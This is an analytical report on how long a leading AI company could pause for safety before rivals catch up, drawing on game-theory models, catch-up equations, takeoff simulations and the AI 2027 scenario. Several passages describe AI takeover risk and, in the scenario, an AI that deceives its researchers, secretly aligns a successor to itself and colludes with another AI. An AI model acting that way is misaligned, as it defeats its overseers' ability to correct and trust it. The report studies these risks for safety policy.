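There is also a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises how the same letters are used in *AI 2040*, the scenario that the roadmap supplements. In that scenario, Plan A is a deal with China, Plan B is gaining time by sabotaging other countries' efforts, Plan C is "Burn the Lead", and Plan D is a race to superintelligence.

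Plan C is the only plan in which a company pauses relying on its own lead. If safety work goes three times as fast, Plan C's pause of two to nine months yields 6 to 27 research-months of it. Plan B would yield 36 to 108, and Plan A's ten years would yield 360. Even at a tenfold speed-up, Plan C yields at most 90 research-months, a quarter of what Plan A yields at threefold. A well-chosen stopping point can make a short pause several times as productive, but that isn't enough for nine months to match Plan A's ten years.

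Greenblatt and Larsen write that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and they recommend the plan for a company that can't get more time. Greenblatt still argues that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the people who run and work at AI companies matter most.

### How much time safety needs

Estimates of how long the safety work would take vary far more than estimates of the lead. In one commentator's reconstruction of Greenblatt's case for an early handover, a rival is three months from runaway self-improvement. Dealing with that safely might require breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy that would take humans 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times the three-month lead.

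AI under close human supervision probably couldn't do that much in three months. Even with techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge, people might keep up with a tenfold speed-up but not a hundredfold one. Unsupervised AI perhaps could do it. It might think 50 times as fast as a person, gain another factor of 10 to 20 from having 100,000 workers instead of 1,000, and gain a factor of three from working around the clock. Multiplied together, these would make the work at least 1,500 times as fast, and the argument would still hold if the true figure were a third of that. The conclusion is that the company should hand the work over early, to fairly weak models. Testers are more likely to notice if weaker models are deceiving them, and an early handover leaves the AIs more of the company's lead to work in.

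This argument treats the deadline as fixed, which makes waiting look worse than it is. If the company hands over to a treacherous AI after one month instead of six, it loses five months in which the rival might have stumbled or governments might have stepped in. Even *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which supports handing over, warns that a rushed handover carries huge risks and says that more time for safety work would be highly preferable.

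The AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean work, thinks far more time is needed. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap on capability research would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent a takeover. They would use the year to set up a more lasting measure, such as an international agreement.

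By contrast, Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, and he adds in the November essay that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. He and Lifland may disagree partly about the goal, since a year or two could greatly reduce a risk without making it very small.

The rest of the disagreement may come from different views of how much work there is and how fast AI can do it. If the work would take people 25 to 125 years and supervised AI makes it ten times as fast, it would take 2.5 to 12.5 calendar years. That matches the "many years" of the AI Futures Project, and most of the range is longer than Plan B offers. At the same speed, one or two years would be enough only if the work amounted to 10 to 20 research-years, or three to six if AI made it only three times as fast. Amodei gives no such figure, and the 25 to 125 years are a guess, so this arithmetic can't show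 who is right. But anyone who expects AI to do decades of research in a three-month pause has to explain who will check it.

The work also doesn't have to be finished for a pause to end. A longer pause is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk by more than it costs, and Mindplex reports that in Bostrom's analysis this usually means a delay of months or a few years. Very fast safety progress favours a short wait because the risk drops quickly, and very slow progress favours a short wait because little improves. A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at r and falls at a rate k per year, as r × e^(−kt), and each year of waiting costs as much as a chance c of catastrophe. The best length of pause is then

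t = ln(k × r / c) / k

or zero if k × r is less than c. Take r as 20% and c as 1%. If safety work cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 5% a year, there is no reason to wait. At a rate of 100% the best pause is three years, and at 1,000% it is about six months. The longest is a little over seven years, at a rate of about 14%. Bostrom counts waiting as expensive because people who might have benefited from advanced AI die in the meantime. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would set c much lower and wait longer.

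A leader could also keep pausing after its rivals pass it, which Carlsmith calls "dropping out of the race". The company could put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever is ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen think such a sacrifice would also show governments how serious the danger is. But competitors might ignore the research or use it badly, and chief executives would strongly resist falling behind. Greenblatt and Larsen still find it quite plausible that dropping out will seem obviously right in hindsight.

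How much safety the company would give up by dropping out depends on how much more careful it is than its rival. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If a company faced those odds, staying ahead would reduce the risk by only ten percentage points. Dropping out would be safer if the company's research or example reduced the risk from the rival's AI by more than that.

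### What the capability gap is still good for

A large gap may not make a pause longer, but it gives the leader better AI help with research during it. In the three-month example, a leader at tenfold has five times as much AI help as one at twofold. A large gap also gives the leader better defences. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If the leader's models can find software flaws before the rival's can, the leader may be able to get those flaws fixed in time, though this advantage shrinks throughout the pause.

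An advantage in computing power lasts longer, because a pause in research doesn't take chips away. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The US could therefore give up part of its lead to work on safety and security, and still match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. That would give it more freedom to pause than its lead of a few months suggests. More defenders help less, however, if a single successful attack is enough to do the damage.

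The gap can also help the leader negotiate for more time. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using AI labour to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, such as AI inspectors that report whether a country is complying and reveal nothing else. The leader can also use capable models to demonstrate the danger to governments. If negotiation extended a company's nine months to the ten years of Plan A, it would be worth far more than any speed-up during the nine months.

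Negotiation is a reason to stop earlier than the roadmap recommends. Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the US is serious. In the three-month example, stopping at a twofold speed-up instead of a tenfold one gives up 24 research-months of safety work. But a deal that added ten years at the twofold speed-up would yield 240 research-months. On that measure alone, stopping early is better if it raises the chance of such a deal by more than ten percentage points. If human review caps the speed-up at threefold, stopping early has to raise the chance by only a little over one percentage point.

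## Leaders and followers in economics and game theory

So far, this report has taken the rival's speed as given. Economists and game theorists have modelled how a follower's speed depends on the leader, and when a leader that can stop would want to.

### Comparing the lag with the takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the lag between the leading AI project and the next with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before any other has started one. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

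To see what lags are realistic, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, four with satellites, one with human spaceflight, four with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

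They are also a rough historical record of catch-up times. If the United States had stopped all work on nuclear weapons after its first test in 1945, the Soviet test would still have come about 49 months later, unless the Soviet project depended on American work done after 1945. Bostrom notes that espionage and published information helped many of the laggards.

In Bostrom's example of a medium-length takeoff, the process takes a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, then three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival enters the final three-month stage, and could use that time to disable the rival's project.

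That makes the six-month lag decisive for a leader willing to use its power. A leader that stops in month 12 and doesn't interfere with its rival has only six months before the rival finishes too, in month 18. Stopping in month 9 would also have given it six months, but with a far less capable system. The ratio of the lag to the length of the takeoff helps predict whether one project could dominate, but the time a pausing leader has depends on the lag itself.

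### The gap as a safety budget

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask how much safety a leader can choose without losing the race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

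Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as the first figure is no larger than the second, which means

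s ≤ Δ / e

At full enmity, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its capability gap. A gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the same gap allows a level of 0.6, because the second team would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win by taking a large risk.

In this model, the size of the gap determines how much safety the leader can take on and still stay ahead, because nothing in the model takes time. Teams choose once, their scores are compared immediately, and the second team can't advance while the leader is being careful. In a real pause, safety work takes time, and how long the leader can pause with a given gap before losing the lead depends on the rival's speed.

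The formula still works after the change if capability stands for a finishing date. If one team needs 12 months to build its AI without precautions and its rival needs 15, the first team can spend up to three months on precautions and still finish first. But this three-month gap is already a length of time, not a difference between two models. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a dynamic process could replace their single choice.

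The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has the same feature. Two countries decide whether to race or accept a moratorium on superintelligence. If both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its capability advantage, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and e is here the mathematical constant. An advantage equal to σ gives a 73% chance of winning, and one twice as large gives 88%. The formula doesn't include the length of the pause.

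### Leaders that can stop and restart

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include time in their model. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from zero up to the same maximum speed. A safety threshold, the highest capability that is currently safe, rises at a constant rate slower than that maximum. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

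In one possible equilibrium, the follower races whenever it is behind. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. If the follower catches up first and the firms aren't too far above the threshold, both stop, and they later advance together as fast as safety does.

For example, suppose capability is measured in months of full-speed progress. The leader stops six months ahead of its rival and four months above the safety threshold, which rises at half of full speed. The threshold would take eight months to reach the leader's level, but the rival takes only six. When the rival catches up, both firms are one month above the threshold, so they wait another two months together. The leader's pause lasts eight months even though its catch-up time was six. A pause can continue after the rival catches up if the rival also wants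 to stop.

Whether a firm wants to keep pace with safety instead of racing depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances at half the racing speed. Pacing then lowers each firm's profit growth by about ten percentage points a year, so both are better off pacing if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. Each may still be tempted to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

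Secrecy has opposite effects in the two game-theoretic models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it lowers the risk of disaster, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts back on safety. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% if nobody knows any team's capability and 83% if everyone knows them all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The second result seems more relevant to a pause lasting months, since the leader needs to know when to end it.

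However, this model can't represent cases where catch-up time differs from the capability gap. The firms' top speed never changes, so a six-month gap always takes six months to close. Safety also advances at the same rate whether or not anyone pauses, and a firm that is behind adds no danger.

A laboratory game provides some support for the assumption that followers race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and they also considered their opponent's last move. A leader's restraint might therefore make a rival less reckless, both by setting an example and by letting the rival narrow the gap, although a simple game is weak evidence about companies.

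### Catching up by learning from the leader

Growth economists have long studied how countries catch up with the most advanced economy, and many build on a 1966 model by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps. As *Human capital, innovation and technology diffusion* explains, the model assumes that the further behind an economy is, the more it can gain from others' technology, and that a better-educated economy absorbs that technology faster. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) added the follower's own innovation to the model.

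The same idea gives a simple equation for a leader that has stopped. Let G be the capability gap in research-years and g the follower's own progress per year. Let f be the spillover rate, the fraction of the gap that the follower would close per year through the leader's ideas alone. Then

dG/dt = −g − fG

and, starting from a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

catch-up time = (1/f) × ln(1 + f × G₀ / g)

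If the gap is 2.5 research-years, the follower's own progress is 2 research-years per year and the spillover rate is 1, the follower catches up in ln(2.25) = 0.81 years, or about 10 months. Without spillovers it would take 15 months. At first the follower gains 4.5 research-years per year, more than half of it from the leader's ideas. By the end it gains only 2 per year, because it has none of the leader's ideas left to absorb.

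The table gives the catch-up time in months for the same gap of 2.5 research-years.

| Follower's own progress per year | No spillovers | f = 1 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 21.5 | 11.1 |

Spillovers help a weak follower most. They also reduce how much a larger gap lengthens catch-up time. Without spillovers, doubling the gap to 5 research-years raises the catch-up time in the first row from 15 months to 30. At f = 1, the same change raises it only from 9.7 months to 15.

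Still, a follower that depends on the leader's ideas takes longer to catch up than its calendar lag suggests. Suppose both companies have been advancing at the same constant speed, and a share p of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The equation then gives

catch-up time = calendar lead × −ln(1 − p) / p

At p = 50% the catch-up time is 1.4 times the calendar lead, and at 90% it is 2.6 times. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Both numbers are inputs taken from judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the 12 months are only as reliable as the original judgment. Given these inputs, Gan's model implies that the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from the leader. At that share, the simpler formula gives a close result of 12.4 months.

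The equation assumes that a follower learns fastest when it is furthest behind, which may be wrong for very large gaps. Bostrom compares such a follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to shelter behind the riders in front. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) allows for a similar effect, in which a country that starts too far behind can grow more slowly than the leader. If the follower in the first example can use only ideas up to one research-year beyond its own level, it gains 3 research-years per year until the gap is down to one research-year. That takes six months, and closing the rest takes another five, so the follower catches up in about 11 months instead of under 10.

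Catch-up time also depends on whose ideas the follower uses. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a leading project that makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. Public research would keep helping the follower after the leader paused, and that help wouldn't shrink as the follower closed the gap. If the 2.5 research-years per year that the follower initially gained from the leader came from public research instead, the follower would catch up in under seven months.

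### RAND's model of a lasting lead

All of this assumes that the follower eventually catches up. In a RAND report, Sytsma examines when a follower might never catch up if the leader keeps going. He models two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income.

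Feedback from wider use and hardware spending tends to widen the gaps between leaders and followers, while imitation and saturated markets tend to shrink them. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, after which its initial advantages fade and feedback becomes the main influence on the gap.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let λ_x and λ_z be the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps grow by themselves, with negative values meaning that they shrink. Let β be the effect of deployment on technology and ρ the effect of technology on deployment. The blocs converge if

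λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

For example, if both gaps shrink at 25% a year and the cross-effects are weak, with β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the product of the shrinkage rates (0.0625) is greater than βρ (0.005) and the lead disappears. If both gaps shrink at 20% a year but β and ρ are both 0.9, the product of the rates (0.04) is less than βρ (0.81) and the lead grows. This happens even without AI that improves itself, because deployment and technology reinforce each other strongly enough.

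Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 21% of them. In 28% the blocs diverged, but the leader's income stayed below 100 times the follower's, and in 51% it reached that level. A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs converged, but it made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a 24-month one.

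These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma drew λ_x uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly five-eighths of the runs began with a technology gap that widened by itself. Nearly 80% of those runs reached a hundredfold income gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The simulations show that a lasting lead is possible under many assumptions, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

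Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The more forceful response combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. At full strength, it prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing technology, but only about 12% of those that arose with it. Starting earlier raised the latter figure to about 25%.

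Sytsma concludes that a follower gains more by acting while the gap is small than by acting more forcefully later. The evidence is strongest in runs where technology reinforces itself. In the other runs, the full-strength response worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points.

### The same model with a stopped leader

Sytsma assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend and stay under control, so the leader has no safety reason to stop. The model also doesn't include a leader that chooses to stop, but its equations can be adapted to describe one.

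The model tracks only differences between the blocs, so the leader's own speed doesn't appear. Removing the leader's initial advantages therefore doesn't stop it, because both blocs would keep making the same underlying progress. If imitation closed 14% of the technology gap each year, the gap would halve about every five years but never fully close.

A full pause subtracts all of the leader's technological progress, leaving the follower's own progress plus imitation. This is the catch-up equation again, with a spillover rate of −λ_x. If the gap is 2.5 research-years and the follower's own progress is 2 a year, catching up takes about 14 months with imitation at 14% a year, and just under 13 months at 30%, the fastest rate in Sytsma's range. Gan's follower absorbs nearly 11% of the gap every month, a rate of about 1.3 a year, and would catch up in nine months. Neither Sytsma's range nor Gan's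 rate comes from measurements of AI companies copying one another.

When λ_x is positive, the technology gap grows by itself, without limit, because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI. A full pause ends that growth, so the leader gains no extra time from it. With no imitation, the follower closes the gap in 15 months at its own speed, and sooner if its research accelerates on the way.

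The paused leader can still use its income to buy chips, but this effect is modest in Sytsma's hardware equation. With mid-range values, an income twice the follower's would by itself sustain a hardware lead of only about 16%.

In this model, when technology reinforces itself, any lead grows, including a rival's. A leader that restarts after being overtaken by even a little could therefore keep falling further behind. Gan's overtaken leader could still win because it was much faster than its rival at the same level, but Sytsma's leader has no such advantage once its head start has faded.

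Even a leader that resumes just in time would need years to recover its position. If the pause closed 90% of the technology gap, self-reinforcement alone would take 4.6 years to restore the gap when λ_x is 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range, and 23 years when λ_x is 0.1.

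## Simulations and scenarios of a leader that slows down

In the cases covered so far, the leader either stops completely or slows to a speed it chooses. Most actual proposals restrict only one step in building AI, such as starting a large training run or using a new model for research, and it is hard to guess how much such a rule would slow the whole company. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has simulated several of these rules.

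### How the takeoff model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading company as it automates its own research. The main inputs are the company's human staff and its computing power, which it needs to train models and run experiments. Training compute and better algorithms determine how capable its AI is. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the compute has the same effect as doubling the training compute.

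More capable AI then speeds up research. It writes code faster, so experiments start sooner, and it gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called *research taste*. Faster research leads to better algorithms, which make the AI even more capable. This loop weakens as new ideas get harder to find and experiments have to wait for chips.

The model reports when the company's AI passes five milestones.

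| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all of the company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all of its human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person beats the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice as much as they beat the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

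Once AI does all the research, improvements in its research taste can keep speeding up progress without more chips or faster coding. With Lifland's median estimates for the newer model, each doubling of research speed from this effect takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. In the older model behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months in the newer model's median case, and 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 months in the older model. The newer model also lets the company buy more chips over time, so progress in its full simulations is faster than these figures suggest.

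*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds the leading AI's training run to its model, because a better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains one with it. This change matters for simulating pauses, and it makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

### What partial pauses cost the leader

In December 2026, Lifland published simulated delays from the two measures Anthropic had just announced and from the longer waiting period Amodei proposed. Gould and Bostock used the latest takeoff model from Lifland's group to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table shows how much later the leader reaches each milestone.

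| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. For the 60–90 day period, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A six-week delay to one pretraining run has a much smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

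A single wait costs a company less than its full length because research carries on with the previous model. Suppose the previous model allows research to run at a fraction q of the speed the new one would allow. Then

delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − q)

A 60-day wait sets the company back six days if the old model is 90% as useful as the new one, and 30 days if it is half as useful. The formula applies as long as the company doesn't finish another model during the wait.

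However, the company has to wait after every new model, and the delays add up. Suppose each model takes one research-year to build and doubles the speed of research. The company starts with model A, which lets it work at twice the unassisted speed. The table shows the month in which it finishes each later model under different waiting periods.

| Model finished | No wait | Half a month | Two months | Nine months |
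|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 9.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| D | 10.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| E | 11.3 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| F | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 21.8 |

With a two-month wait, model C is one month late and model F more than three. Later milestones also slip further in the AI Futures Project's results. Shorter waits cause more delay per day of waiting. The half-month wait delays model F by twice its length, but the nine-month wait delays it by only slightly more than nine months. With a long wait, the company finishes new models before it is allowed to use the previous ones, so the waits overlap. This probably also explains why Gould and Bostock find 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for the 14-day rule and 2.1 for the 60-day rule.

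Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives a simpler estimate, in which six more generations of models, with a 14-day wait for each, would add 84 days before AI gets out of control. This assumes that research stops completely during each wait. Häggström calls the assumption optimistic and still finds 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37, hopelessly short.

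The nine-month column corresponds to a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Such a rule hinders companies little while models improve slowly and a lot when they improve fast, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose it. The rule also delays when an AI becomes capable enough to sabotage research or secretly align its successor to itself.

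The pretraining delay sets the leader back so little because almost everything else continues. Researchers keep improving algorithms and data, so the training run can use six more weeks of improvements when it starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this kind of build-up an algorithmic overhang. It is one reason her proposed waiting period lets a company keep training a new model but bars staff from using it for anything except safety testing. A six-week full pause would set the leader back about six weeks, minus whatever time it gained from having more chips when it restarted.

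The AI Futures Project estimates that restricting compute would delay companies more than a 60–90 day waiting period would. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay. Such a cap works immediately, but a waiting period has its largest effect later, when successive models differ more. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and think that combining them would be best if politics allowed it.

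### How reliable the simulated delays are

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model has also predicted recent events poorly. Lifland and colleagues arrived at their multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large below 4%.

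Keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring them to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If February were right, a waiting period that began in January would have almost no time to delay that milestone, though it could still delay later ones.

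METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, though fewer guesses don't necessarily make a forecast better. In February 2026, METR's model predicted that AI research would be almost completely automated in late 2032, about five years later than Lifland and colleagues now expect. If progress were that slow, successive models would differ less and a short waiting period would set the leader back very little.

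The simulated delays are therefore rough. The conclusion that a single wait causes a delay shorter than the wait itself is more reliable, because it requires only that older models remain useful for research. Repeated waits can cause a total delay longer than one wait, as the 37-day delay under the 14-day rule shows, but shorter than all the waits combined.

### What the delays mean for a rival

All of these figures measure how much later the leader reaches a milestone. The AI Futures Project's online policy explorer includes a competitor, and Lifland's example there compares a leading American laboratory with a Chinese one. But he reports only the leader's delays, and calculating the change in its lead from them requires a further assumption about the rival.

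If the rival would otherwise follow the same path at the same speed, the leader's calendar lead at any milestone is

lead at the milestone = present lead − leader's delay + rival's delay

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If every American company adopted a 60–90 day waiting period and Chinese companies were unaffected, the lead would shrink to between two and six months by the time the Americans had a Superhuman AI Researcher. At Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the Americans could be from 4.5 months ahead to one month behind. With a 14-day period, they would still be about three to seven months ahead at that point.

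The rival may slow down too. The same proposal estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. If a Chinese developer lost one month for every two that the leader lost, a five-month delay would cut a four-month lead to a month and a half.

A difference in computing power could matter even more. Parrack estimates that a leading American company would do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart at equal capability. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and a year away from some milestone. Getting there from the rival's present level would take 15 months at the leader's pace but 28.5 months at the rival's, so the rival would arrive 16.5 months after the leader. A five-month delay would still leave the leader almost a year ahead.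 This calculation leaves out copying, which could bring the rival there much sooner.

A company that adopts a waiting period alone could also lose ground to domestic competitors. If another American company is two weeks behind Anthropic on the same path and has no such rule, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would let that company catch up at Superhuman AI Researcher and be two weeks ahead at Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

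Waiting periods also use up lead that the company could have saved for a later full pause. If a leader is four months ahead of an unaffected rival and loses two months to waiting periods, it has only two months of lead left when it reaches Superhuman AI Researcher. In return, it gets more time with each earlier model. Saving that time for a full pause with a better model might produce more safety research, but waiting periods protect the company along the way by giving it time to test each model before using it to help build the next one.

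### The leader's choice in AI 2027

The simulations apply a rule to calculate a delay, but they leave out the people who decide whether to slow down and how a rival's government might respond. Kokotajlo and colleagues explore both in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, drawing on trends, wargames and expert feedback, then started again from scratch. After finishing one ending, they added a more hopeful one that begins from roughly the same premises. They describe the scenario as an attempt at prediction, not a recommendation.

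The leader in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2026, its AI helps it make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. This multiplier rises to three with Agent-2 in January 2027. In February, China steals Agent-2's weights, which gives its leading developer, DeepCent, a model close to the frontier. OpenBrain stays ahead because it has more computing power and soon builds Agent-3, which raises the multiplier to four. By September, Agent-4 has raised it to 50.

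OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and working towards its own goals. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with DeepCent about two months behind. At a multiplier of 50, that lead amounts to more than eight years of research at normal speed, but DeepCent would close it in two months of a full pause if it could repeat OpenBrain's path at the same speed.

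In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and fear of China helps persuade the government to give the new AI increasing power. DeepCent builds a misaligned AI of its own. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace agreement but serves their own interests, and they eventually kill almost everyone. OpenBrain keeps its lead over DeepCent throughout but gains no safety from it, because it never uses the lead to fix its models.

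In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, confirms that it is misaligned and shuts it down. The company goes back to an older model and builds safer ones whose reasoning people can read. DeepCent keeps going and narrows the gap. The US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to bring other American companies' chips under OpenBrain's control. OpenBrain then has far more compute than its rival, so it can slow down and still build a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. DeepCent's AI is misaligned, and it makes a secret deal with the American AI against China's interests.

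The slowdown succeeds because the safety work takes only months and the government finds the leader more chips. Both are assumptions of the scenario, so its ending isn't evidence that two months would be enough in reality or that a real government would act in time. The scenario does show how a short calendar lead could support a longer slowdown, because extra computing power lets the leader recover some of the time it spends on safety. The same advantage allowed Gan's overtaken leader to win.

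### Comparing the scenario with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90% in August. By November, after METR's report, the same forecasters calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

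These comparisons test only the predicted speed of AI progress. A scenario could predict that speed correctly and still be wrong about how far behind the rivals are, or how a government would respond on learning that a model is misaligned. Repeated simulations can at least estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, given their assumptions, while a scenario follows one or two paths in detail without saying how likely they are.

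One objection to AI 2027 is that it gives a single company too large a lead, and Kokotajlo has largely accepted this. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he still expected roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later, but didn't expect any one company to be as far ahead as OpenBrain is in the scenario.

A smaller lead over other American companies would change the committee's choice. If one of them were two weeks behind OpenBrain instead of several months, it would catch up long before DeepCent, and OpenBrain's pause would mostly give the lead to a domestic competitor. The slowdown ending avoids this by putting the other American companies' chips under OpenBrain's control. In a closer race, the government would have to take control of those chips in the same way, or stop the companies too, within days of the decision to pause.

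## Measured gaps between AI developers

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's decision depends on whether its nearest rival is two weeks or two months behind. Outsiders estimate the lags between real companies from benchmark scores and release dates.

### Reading a lag off a curve

Analysts usually measure a leader's calendar lead by plotting the best score any leading developer had reached by each date. The lead is the time since that curve passed the score of the rival's best current model.

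Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so the index can cover models tested on different benchmarks. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

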